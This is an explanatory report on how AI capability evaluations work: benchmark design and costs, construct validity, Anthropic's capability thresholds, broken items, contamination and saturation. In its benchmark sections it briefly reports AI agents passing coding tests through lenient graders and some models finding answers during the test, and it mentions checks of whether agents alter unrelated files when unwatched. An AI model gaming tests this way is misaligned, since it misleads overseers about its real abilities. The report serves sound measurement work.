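# Capability evaluation of AI systems: how the tests work, where they fail, and the institutions needed to run them

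## What a capability evaluation is and what it is used for

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks under controlled conditions, scores the results by rules written beforehand, and infers from the scores how capable the system is. AI companies run these tests before releasing a new system, governments use them to judge risk, and businesses use them when deciding what to buy.

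The hard part of a capability evaluation is inferring an ability from a test score. Hu (2026), in *AI Model Evaluation*, gives a simple example: a researcher who wants to know whether a model can do mathematics writes 1,000 problems, each asking for the product of two three-digit numbers, and counts the right answers. The count measures performance on these multiplication problems, and a further inference is needed to conclude that the model can do mathematics. The score could overstate the model's ability if it found a shortcut that works only on problems of this sort, or understate it if the model lost marks for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Truong and Koyejo's textbook, *AI Measurement Science*, is built on this view of evaluation as estimating a hidden property from observed answers.

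Capability evaluation predates language models, the text-trained networks that most evaluations now test. NIST, the US standards agency, began its evaluations with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. In academic machine learning, the standard test became the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that any research group can run on its own system. The UCI Machine Learning Repository gathered early benchmarks; ImageNet (2009) tested image classification and SuperGLUE (2019) tested language understanding. According to Hu, models reached human-level scores on several major benchmarks within a year of the benchmarks' release. Large language models then widened the range of tasks to evaluate, because one model could attempt any task that could be put into words. Some of those tasks could cause harm, and from 2023 developers and outside researchers began to test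 systematically for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological or cyber attack. Britain and the United States each announced a government AI safety institute in November 2023. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links such bodies in nine countries and the European Union, was formed in November 2024 and has since issued a *Best Practice* guide for outside evaluators.

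### Capability, propensity, safeguards and audits

Capability means what a system can do when someone sets it up properly and it tries. Related kinds of examination measure other things. In computer security, for example, a capability evaluation measures whether a system can find a flaw in a practice program, while a propensity evaluation measures how often it looks for flaws when nobody asked it to. A safeguard test, often called red-teaming, measures whether a determined user can get round the developer's refusals and filters. In an audit, an outsider with access to non-public information checks the company's claims and practices against a standard, for instance whether it ran the tests it says it ran.

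Confusing a model's skill with the effect of its safeguards leads to wrong conclusions. A model that refuses every question on a security test scores zero because of its safeguards, regardless of its skill. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to record whether safeguards were on or off, and why.

Which studies fall outside the term is less settled. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) excludes studies of people working with AI because they measure the effect of a system in use. That distinction is reasonable in theory, but the people who judge whether a capability is dangerous increasingly want those studies, so any survey of the field has to include them.

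### One item from start to finish

In this report, the model is the trained network alone, and the system is the model together with its tools, instructions and safeguards. An agent is a model that acts in steps with tools, for example by running commands on a computer. The scaffold is the software that runs those steps by passing each of the model's requests to the right tool and returning the result. A test of an agent always measures the model and scaffold together, as Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out.

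A single task in a benchmark is called an item. An item might be a bug in an open-source calendar program that makes monthly appointments set for the 31st vanish in shorter months. Benchmark builders take such items from the public history of real projects, which contains both the original complaint and a human programmer's repair. The agent receives the complaint and a copy of the whole program from before the repair, with no hint about where the fault lies. *XAgent* (2026), a bug-repair system, also got no such hints for its 300 items, which came from 12 Python projects.

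The model gets a short instruction to resolve the issue. It lists the files, searches them for the code that handles repeating appointments, and opens the most likely one. It writes a short test that reproduces the bug, changes a function, and reruns the test. When the appointments reappear, it outputs a message that the work is finished. The scaffold saves everything the model read, wrote and did in a record called the transcript.

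A grader then checks the agent's work. The grader may be a person, a language model or, as here, an ordinary program. The program applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the calendar and runs two groups of tests that the agent never saw, those that failed before the repair and those that passed. All of them must now pass, and a single failure means that the item counts as unsolved. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) uses this rule. The agent's closing message does not affect the result. Anthropic makes the same point with the example of a travel agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

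SWE-Bench Pro, a current benchmark of this kind, has 731 public items, so the verdict on one item changes the reported score by only about 0.14 percentage points. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or from roughly 170 solved items to 587.

A software firm that sees the 80% score might let an agent draft repairs for its engineers to review. That decision assumes that the firm's bugs resemble the benchmark's and that a maintainer would accept code that passes the tests. AI developers use such scores too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that scores on an earlier bug-repair benchmark became standard in release announcements, and that the company tracks the ability behind them as part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI stopped using that benchmark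 in February 2026 because of growing contamination, meaning that test material had entered the models' training data.

### The main formats and what they cost

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) arranges test formats along a gradient from single questions to open-ended real-world trials. Tests closer to the open-ended end look more like real work, but they are also more expensive per task and much harder to repeat.

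Question-and-answer tests are the cheapest. The model answers each question once, often by choosing from given options, and a program checks the answer against a key. When Stanford researchers ran HELM, a suite of 42 such test scenarios, in 2022, the fees per commercial model ranged from $85 to $10,926, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). The format gives a quick, broad picture of what a model knows but is a poor measure of what it can do with that knowledge, since few people use models to answer multiple-choice questions.

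Agent tasks, like the calendar repair, show whether a system can carry a job through many steps. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), researchers made 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or a little under $2 a run. Costs vary widely. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one pass through 50 bug-repair items can cost anywhere from $4 to $1,600, depending on the model, the scaffold and how much text the model may process. Running the whole leaderboard eight times to see how consistent the results are would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Building the items takes effort too. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* began with more than 2,000 candidates and kept 163. In a longer essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues note that project maintainers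 would reject many of the repairs that pass.

When a task has no answer key, the evaluator needs experts to judge the result. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, used tasks from 44 occupations that would take a professional seven hours on average. Other professionals then compared the model's work with a human's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour, and the design called for nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks. That is about 2,000 hours of expert time per model, or less if graders ranked several products in one sitting. Preparing such a test can take as long. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which covers financial spreadsheets, took about 2,095 person-hours to prepare, roughly one person's working year.

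Using a language model as the grader saves money, but people still have to check whether its grades can be trusted. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, automatic grading cost 27 cents a report and $629 for all 2,304. *DRBench Pro* used ten annotators with PhD-level training to check the grader on a sample of 12 reports. In *GDPval*, the automatic grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

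Uplift studies measure whether people get further on a task with an AI system's help, which benchmarks cannot show. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes them as evaluations in the style of a randomised controlled trial, in which one group works with the AI system, another works without it, and the difference between their results is the uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) set 153 novices basic tasks in a biology laboratory, with one of the two groups having internet access but no language model. METR (2026), an evaluation organisation, reports that the study cost $1.9 million and took eight weeks in the laboratory and more than a year's work by a team of four. By the same account, two leading biology benchmarks cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so the study's cost is not unusual, and staff and time are scarcer than money.

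In what Kapoor and colleagues call open-world evaluations, an agent gets one long, open-ended job in a real or nearly real setting. People may step in when it meets an obstacle irrelevant to the test, and researchers then study the transcript closely. Anthropic had agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, for about $20,000. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention and cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest was spent on the agent repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. Such a trial can show that something is possible, but it can't cleanly rank models, because with so few runs, luck can outweigh the difference between two agents.

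### Four uses, four different tests

To compare models, an evaluator has to keep everything else the same. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety therefore tests every model with the same setup. But instructions that suit one model may handicap another. The International Network considers identical grading essential, while the choice to use identical instructions depends on the purpose. A comparison requires only the order of the models, which can take much less computing to find. Researchers cut the computing for HELM by a factor of 100 to 200 and got nearly the same ranking.

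A release decision depends on about the most a system could do in capable hands, so its average performance under standard settings is the wrong measure. Evaluators adjust instructions, tools and computing budget until the ability shows. They also have little time. METR notes that companies usually have days or a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, and that four new leading models appeared while the laboratory study was running. For some years, evaluators could assume that a model that did worse than experts on biology questions was unlikely to be much help to an amateur. They could no longer rely on this by early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 was outscoring 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That score did not prove that the model was dangerous, however. In Hong and colleagues' study, novices working with mid-2025 models showed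 no significant gain in completing the core tasks from end to end.

Policy moves more slowly than model releases and concerns effects on people across many models, so the more expensive evaluation formats are worth running for it. METR proposes uplift studies about every six months, whose results would show how far to trust the cheaper benchmarks run on each new model in between. The proposal depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after release, which they cannot do for a model whose weights anyone can download. Open-ended trials also serve policy by providing early warning. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, told Apple about their app four weeks before publishing so that the company could prepare for automated spam.

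A buyer has the narrower question of whether a product will do their organisation's work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft guide from January 2026, lists procurement among the decisions that benchmarks can inform, but notes that they cannot meet every objective. ANSI (2026), the American standards institute, reported that NIST sought comments in August on a second draft, a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests. They can start small, and Anthropic suggests 20 to 50 tasks taken from real failures. The buyer should also check consistency, which a best-case demonstration does not show. An agent that succeeds on three out of four attempts has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

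## Defining the capability and the criteria

Psychologists use the word "construct" for an ability that nobody can observe directly, such as mathematical reasoning. They have worked for more than a century on how to infer constructs from test answers. AI evaluators now face the same problem and have adopted much of the vocabulary.

### From ability to score to conclusion

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, into a construct (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (giving short answers to the problems) and a score (the share of answers that exactly match the key). Someone then uses the score to draw a conclusion about how well the model reasons, and each of these steps can go wrong independently.

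A benchmark's items may be a poor sample of the ability it is meant to measure. For example, the AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on a benchmark built from these problems and still fail on larger numbers. Items can also require abilities that the test isn't meant to measure. GSM8K requires reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and a wrong answer doesn't show which of them the model lacked. Its creators gave their own model a calculator, but if some evaluators provide one and others don't, their scores aren't comparable. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 12 × 7 + 5, and having the grader calculate the result.

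Scoring problems are often clerical. A program that looks for an exact match will mark a correct answer wrong if it is written in an unexpected form. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues examined require a specific output format, which can itself be difficult for a model to produce. Scores can also be too high. Models do significantly worse on new problems written in the style of GSM8K than on the original benchmark, probably because of contamination.

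The more a conclusion goes beyond what a test measured, the more additional evidence it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. From the same evidence, one person concludes that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The textbook claim goes only a little beyond the evidence, and anyone can check it by giving the system the textbook questions. The claim about human reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability, on which Olympiad problems provide very little evidence.

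### What the Oxford review found

Bean and colleagues, a team led from the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how published benchmarks handle these steps. They used a keyword search to narrow 46,114 papers, published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, to 2,189. A language model cut those to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

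Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that researchers widely agree on. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what its builders intended. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the others can't tell whether one model's lead is real or due to chance. For reused material, the results section gives 38.2% for human exams and other existing sources and 42.6% for data from earlier benchmarks, but the recommendations give 38.2% for exams and earlier benchmarks combined.

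Builders aren't always to blame for a contested definition. There is no agreed meaning of "harmlessness", and a builder who picks one and states it clearly has done about as much as they can. Builders have less excuse for the missing statistics.

The percentages are approximate. Most papers had a single reviewer, and when two people coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, and its coverage ends before newer ones such as GDPval.

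### Three views of what a score means

Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim someone wants to make. In their view, nobody can call a test valid or invalid in general, because the same result may support a narrow claim and fail to support a broad one. They borrow five checks from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing:

- whether the items cover the relevant content
- whether the scores agree with an established measure or predict a later outcome
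- whether the test captures the construct and nothing else
- whether the result holds in other settings
- what happens when people act on the result

A claim needs more of this evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluator measured. This approach is practical for anyone who has to use existing benchmarks, since a poor test of reasoning may still be a good test of something narrower.

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that an average score doesn't measure a capability. In its example, someone with no theory of heat wants to take the temperature of a cup of tea. They dip in eight things, including some marked tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and a hand, and count how many react. Five do, so they record the tea's temperature as "62.5%". This number tends to rise with the real temperature, but it would change with a different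 set of objects, and it gives no basis for measuring anything hotter than the objects can register. The paper argues that a score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same faults.

One proposal is to treat capabilities as dispositions, which are properties defined by what something would do under given conditions. A wine glass is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough, and an engineer measures its fragility by finding the force that breaks it. Likewise, an evaluator should measure how a system's success changes as the task gets more demanding. In the proposal's notation, this is p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the features π of the situation and the fixed properties θ of the system. The evaluator first specifies exactly which system is under test, then proposes which features of a task make it hard, measures those features before running the system,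 and finally varies them and records how often the system succeeds.

For arithmetic, the features might be the number of steps, the number of digits and the amount of carrying. Two models could each get 60% of a set of sums right, one by solving every sum up to six digits and none of the longer ones, the other by getting 60% right at every length. A buyer whose invoices never run past five digits should want the first model, but couldn't tell that from the average scores.

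This approach could also help test dangerous abilities. An evaluator who can't ethically set a harmful task could measure performance on harmless tasks with the same demanding features and extrapolate, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without destroying the structure made from it. The evaluator would need to find features that the harmless and harmful tasks really share, which Voudouris and colleagues call the main scientific challenge. They have no general solution to it.

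*Position* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that every score presupposes a theory of capability, whether or not the evaluator states it. Even a plain average assumes that each item is equally informative and that each error is random noise around a true ability. Language models break the second assumption, because rewording a question can shift their performance systematically. A benchmark with only one wording per question can't separate a model's ability from its response to that wording.

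Their experiment used seven open models and eight short language tasks, such as finding rhymes, spotting sarcasm and recommending films, with several wordings of each question. They analysed the answers under four theories: the plain average, item response theory (a statistical method that gives more credit for success on harder items), and two that broke performance down into skills. One model was equally accurate at a word-category task and at spotting sarcasm, but item response theory gave it a higher ability on the word task because those items were harder. The two skill analyses also disagreed. In one, failures at recommending films could count only against social reasoning. The other included a separate skill for world knowledge, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher because gaps in knowledge could explain some of those failures.

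Voudouris and colleagues would object to the word-task result because they think a measurement of one system should never depend on other systems. AI researchers usually apply item response theory by counting an item as hard when many systems fail it, so a system's estimated ability depends partly on which other systems are in the sample. That requirement of independence seems right for judging whether a system can do a job, but much less important for judging only which system does it better.

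Jo and Wilson's result on social reasoning is also a problem for the dispositional view, because someone has to choose which features or skills matter, and that choice can change the finding. Voudouris and colleagues accept that no mature theory yet identifies what makes a problem hard for a language model. As a safeguard, they fix the features before the test. If the number of digits, for example, does not predict failure, the evaluator learns that the hypothesis was wrong. A mistake is harder to catch when the analyst infers a skill from the same answers the skill is supposed to explain.

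The dispositional approach is therefore the best of the three where researchers have a decent idea of what makes a task hard, as in arithmetic. For something like software maintenance they mostly don't, so evaluators are left with Salaudeen and colleagues' advice to claim little beyond what the test measures. Meeting Jo and Wilson's demand takes little effort in either case. They propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators state what a higher score means, what structure they assume in the tasks, which sources of variation they held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under a different theory. Their own experiment suggests that this matters most for statements about how good a model is, which can depend on the choice between the plain average and item response theory. The two methods put the models in much the same order, so the choice hardly affects a ranking.

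### Rankings and pass marks

A leaderboard can show which system is best without showing whether any of them is good enough. It is like a race: somebody wins even if all the runners are slow, and a runner's place changes when a faster one enters. Testing whether a system is good enough is more like a driving test, where the examiner sets the standard beforehand and all the candidates could pass or all could fail.

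In criterion-based scoring, as in a driving test, the evaluator fixes the tasks, the scoring rule and the pass mark in advance, and a system's result doesn't depend on its rivals. On the dispositional view, the mark can be in units of the task, such as the largest number of steps at which a system still succeeds nine times in ten. Unlike a ranking, this method requires somebody to justify the mark, for example by explaining why 80% is enough and 75% isn't.

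Safety decisions need a fixed standard, because a model can be dangerous whatever its rank among other models. Developers' safety frameworks therefore contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability set in advance at which the developer must act. To apply a threshold, the developer describes the harmful ability, chooses tests for it and decides which results would count as reaching the threshold. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic describes the abilities at some length but says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

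### When the threshold leaves the verdict open

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic gives its verdict on each leading model in a system card, the testing report that accompanies a release. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, though the judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same verdict on the next version, Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". For Mythos 5.2 in November, expert teams worked with the model and graders marked their reports, none of which has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the verdict but asked what higher score would have changed it. Without an answer,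 readers can't tell how close a score of 3 is to the threshold.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows that a defined threshold can still be hard to apply. An earlier version referred to models that could fully automate entry-level AI research work. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was reporting that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company rewrote the policy that month. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it replaced a binary trigger for halting training with more flexible responses. METR (2026) then reviewed the AI research part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. One weakness was a survey of model use that had problems with its sample size, its framing and the detail of its questions.

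The rewritten threshold specified a doubling of the rate of progress, which could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that each researcher gets twice as much done. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities. Under the other reading, the company may already have passed the threshold. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's figures on how much code its staff produce to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output by the second quarter of 2026. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate assumes that the new code is as good as the old.

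Under the current policy, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also reached if the company sees capabilities improving at twice the earlier rate, or expects them to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The doubling test leaves several choices open. The April card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Overview*, put the acceleration at 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on the date chosen as the turning point. Anthropic did not count this as reaching the threshold because it attributed the speed-up to human research.

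By November, that explanation was harder to give. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports, found that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this share was uncertain. It also warned that the underlying index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. The threshold concerns AI capabilities as a whole, so the tasks measured are again narrower than the construct.

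Days later, the card for Mythos 5.2, quoted by thezvi, gave Anthropic's own estimate of 1.88 times, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold of 2. thezvi replied that an estimate whose interval includes 2 can't rule out a doubling. Both positions are consistent with the data, so the result passes only if a critic has to show that the model is above the threshold, rather than the developer having to show that it is below. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in its share filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already considered the threshold crossed, in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

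Anthropic defends loose criteria by arguing that the field is moving too fast for anyone to specify the right tests in advance. That is a fair reason to revise a threshold often, but it doesn't explain why a developer couldn't state, before each round of testing, which index and baseline dates it will use, which models count, and whether the central estimate or one end of the interval decides whether the threshold has been crossed.

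### A worked example: the junior programmer's day

A supplier might advertise that its system "can do a day's work of a junior programmer". No test could refute this claim as it stands, because a day's work might mean one task that takes a day, eight tasks of an hour each, or the usual mixture of coding, meetings and questions. An evaluator has to pick one. An evaluator who picks the single long task could define the capability as producing, without human help, a change that the project's maintainers accept, given a written request and a codebase the system has not seen. The request should be one that would take a programmer with under two years' experience six to eight hours. The evaluator also has to name the model, the scaffold, the tools and a spending limit for each task.

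The task population could be every request of that length that junior programmers completed at 30 firms over the past year. The evaluator draws 200 at random, keeping bug repairs, new features and other common types in their usual proportions. Public bug reports would be easier to get, but they come mostly from open-source projects and would make a convenience sample. Before the test, programmers rate each request on features that probably make it harder, such as how many files the change affects and how much detail the request omits. The evaluator also includes a few dozen shorter and longer requests to find where the success rate begins to fall. The firms keep all the material private.

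The pass mark should come from people doing the same work. If maintainers who don't know who wrote each change accept 80% of those that junior programmers submit for these requests, the evaluator sets the mark at 80%. To allow for luck, the evaluator then requires a result clearly above that mark, which takes roughly 170 acceptances out of 200 rather than 160. The success rate required can greatly affect the result. In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

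A system that passed would have shown that it can handle day-long coding requests of the kind these firms receive. The result would not show:

- whether it could work on one project for a month, where each day's mistakes carry over into the next
- whether it could do the rest of a junior programmer's job, such as finding out from a colleague what a vague request means
- how it would do with programming languages or industries that the 30 firms don't cover
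- whether a firm would save money, which depends on things outside the test, such as how long senior staff spend checking the changes
- what it tends to do when nobody is watching, for example whether it alters files that have nothing to do with the request

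## Building the test set and keeping it unseen

The evaluator in the junior-programmer example could draw requests at random from a complete list. Few benchmark builders have such a list, so they usually start with whatever material is easy to collect. They must then work out how it differs from the tasks they care about, remove the faulty items, and keep the rest out of training data.

### Choosing the tasks

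Jamison (2026) reports in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. If the benchmark questions are a random sample of that population, benchmark accuracy is a fair estimate of generalised accuracy. Otherwise, the evaluator can sometimes correct the score by reweighting the questions.

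Truong and Koyejo give the example of a reasoning benchmark with 60% algebra, 20% geometry and 20% combinatorics, for a use where the three topics come up equally often. Each algebra item should count as 5/9 of an item and each other item as 5/3. A model that solves 90% of the algebra and 60% of the rest has a raw score of 78% and a corrected score of 70%. Reweighting can't correct for a topic that the benchmark leaves out.

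The items also need a range of difficulty, because an item that every model passes or every model fails doesn't help compare them. Builders include some items that are too hard for the best current system, so that the test will still be useful in a year. Models fail these items and broken ones alike, so builders can't tell the two apart from scores alone.

### Checking that the items work

OpenAI put a lot of work into checking SWE-bench Verified, the bug-repair benchmark it later stopped using. In 2024, three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and the company kept 500. For its 2026 audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for features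 that the description didn't mention.

That is about 82 faulty items, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge could hardly have scored above 84%. OpenAI audited only items its model struggled with, so the 59.4% can't be taken as the error rate for the whole benchmark. Such an audit also tends to miss items whose tests are too lenient. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which agents passed 5.2% of the SWE-bench Verified items without a correct repair.

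Zhu and colleagues recommend an "oracle solver", a program that carries out the known solution in the test environment. If the solver fails, something is wrong with the software versions, the files or the grader. An item may still be unfair even if the solver passes. In one SWE-bench Verified item, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which appears nowhere in the description. The known solution passes because the original programmer happened to choose that name. To catch this kind of fault, someone has to attempt the item with only the information the model will get.

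Running an agent that does nothing is also a useful check. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent returning empty replies scored 38%, ahead of one built on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted an empty reply as a correct refusal. Seven of the ten popular agent benchmarks Zhu's team assessed had flaws in how their tasks were set up.

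Statistics can help reviewers decide which items to check first. An item that strong models fail and weak ones pass, for example, may have the wrong answer in its key. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, a textbook chapter, up to 84% of the items flagged by such methods had real errors. That figure doesn't measure how many faulty items the methods missed.

Human baselines show that people can solve the items and give the model's score a point of comparison. The people tested have to match the claim, as in the junior-programmer example, and they need the same instructions, tools and time as the model. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that human baselines are often unavailable or inconsistently measured. For example, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning methods. Its builders checked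 each starting set-up by hand and kept the agents away from the held-out test data, but they name the lack of a human-researcher baseline as their main gap. They compare the agents only with the published methods and with simple tuning of those methods' settings, which doesn't show whether a scientist would have done better.

### How contamination raises a score

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the items and gets all of them right. On the rest it succeeds at its true rate, a. Its observed score is then

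c + (1 − c)a.

If a model's true accuracy is a = 0.6 and it has memorised the answers to a fraction c = 0.2 of the test items, the memorised items contribute 0.2 to its score and the others 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, for a total of 0.68. The inflation is c(1 − a), here 8 percentage points, so weaker models gain more. With the same c, a model with a true accuracy of 0.3 would score 0.44, while one at 0.9 would score 0.92. Contamination that affects every model equally therefore narrows the gaps between them. If it affects only some models, it can change their order. For example, an uncontaminated model at 0.65 would rank below the contaminated one that scored 0.68, even though the contaminated model's true accuracy is 0.6.

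The formula assumes that memory always produces the right answer, that it doesn't help with other items, and that the memorised items are as hard for the model as the rest. The last assumption matters a lot, because the score would stay at 0.60 if the model could have solved all the memorised items anyway, and would rise to 0.80 if it would have failed them all.

Evaluators can't observe c directly, but they can estimate it by comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. Truong and Koyejo describe a hypothetical benchmark where some models score 15 points higher on the older items. For a model with a = 0.6, the formula would put c at 0.15 ÷ 0.4, or 37.5% of those items. This estimate works only if the old and new items are equally difficult. Recent bug reports, for instance, might be harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

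Another method is to prompt a model to reproduce test items from memory. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each SWE-bench Verified item. GPT-5 varied its approach over 15 turns, and a judge model rated how much item-specific detail the responses contained. Each model reproduced the human-written fix or the exact wording of the problem for some items. Because GPT-5 had seen the answers, a second judge checked the strongest cases for questions that gave too much away.

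A model may benefit from having seen an item it can't recite, and it might have solved an item it can recite even without having seen it. OpenAI also published examples but no count, so its results don't give a value for c.

Transcripts sometimes provide more direct evidence. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them included the detail that a particular parameter was added in about version 4.1 of Django, a web framework. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the description did not explicitly require it. This is convincing evidence for that one item, although a Django expert might have remembered the same thing.

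### Saturation

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd reports that models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by September. He was more bullish than most forecasters, but had predicted only 32% for the end of the year. A better model can now gain at most six points, fewer if some of the remaining problems are faulty.

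Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated. A single score of 94% therefore isn't enough to establish saturation, because the other top models' scores matter too.

One index of benchmark saturation is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks showed saturation, and older ones showed it more often.

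The "nearly half" in their headline depends heavily on how the index counts items. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, it treats a benchmark of n items as if it had only √n. Suppose a benchmark has 900 items, and the best model scores 94% and the fifth-best 90%. The index treats the 900 items as 30 and comes to 0.72, which counts as high saturation. Using all 900 would bring it close to zero. Akhtar and colleagues report that only 18.3% of the benchmarks stay in the same saturation band when they use the full number of items, though the order of the benchmarks hardly changes. The study is therefore better evidence of which benchmarks are most saturated than of how many are saturated.

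### Two coding benchmarks abandoned in one year

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. The audit had found broken items and contamination, so the slow rise was not necessarily a sign of saturation. OpenAI concluded that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

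Later in the year OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public items. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken. Human engineers, working five to an item, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. It attributes the faults to the source material, in which maintainers wrote bug reports for each other, often over a long exchange, and wrote tests to check one particular change.

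The best model had passed 80.3% of these items. If 30% are broken, at least a tenth of the benchmark must be both broken and passed. Overly lenient tests explain some of these passes. The agents found such tests to be the main problem in 4.1% of items, and the engineers in 9.4%. Good guesses or memory may explain the rest. OpenAI's probes found some contamination, but much less than before. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were finding the answers during the test.

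### Ways to keep items unseen

The easiest precautions are to password-protect the test files and to add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the test and filter it out of their training data. The marker doesn't work if developers ignore it, and it helps little when the test items come from public code that models train on anyway.

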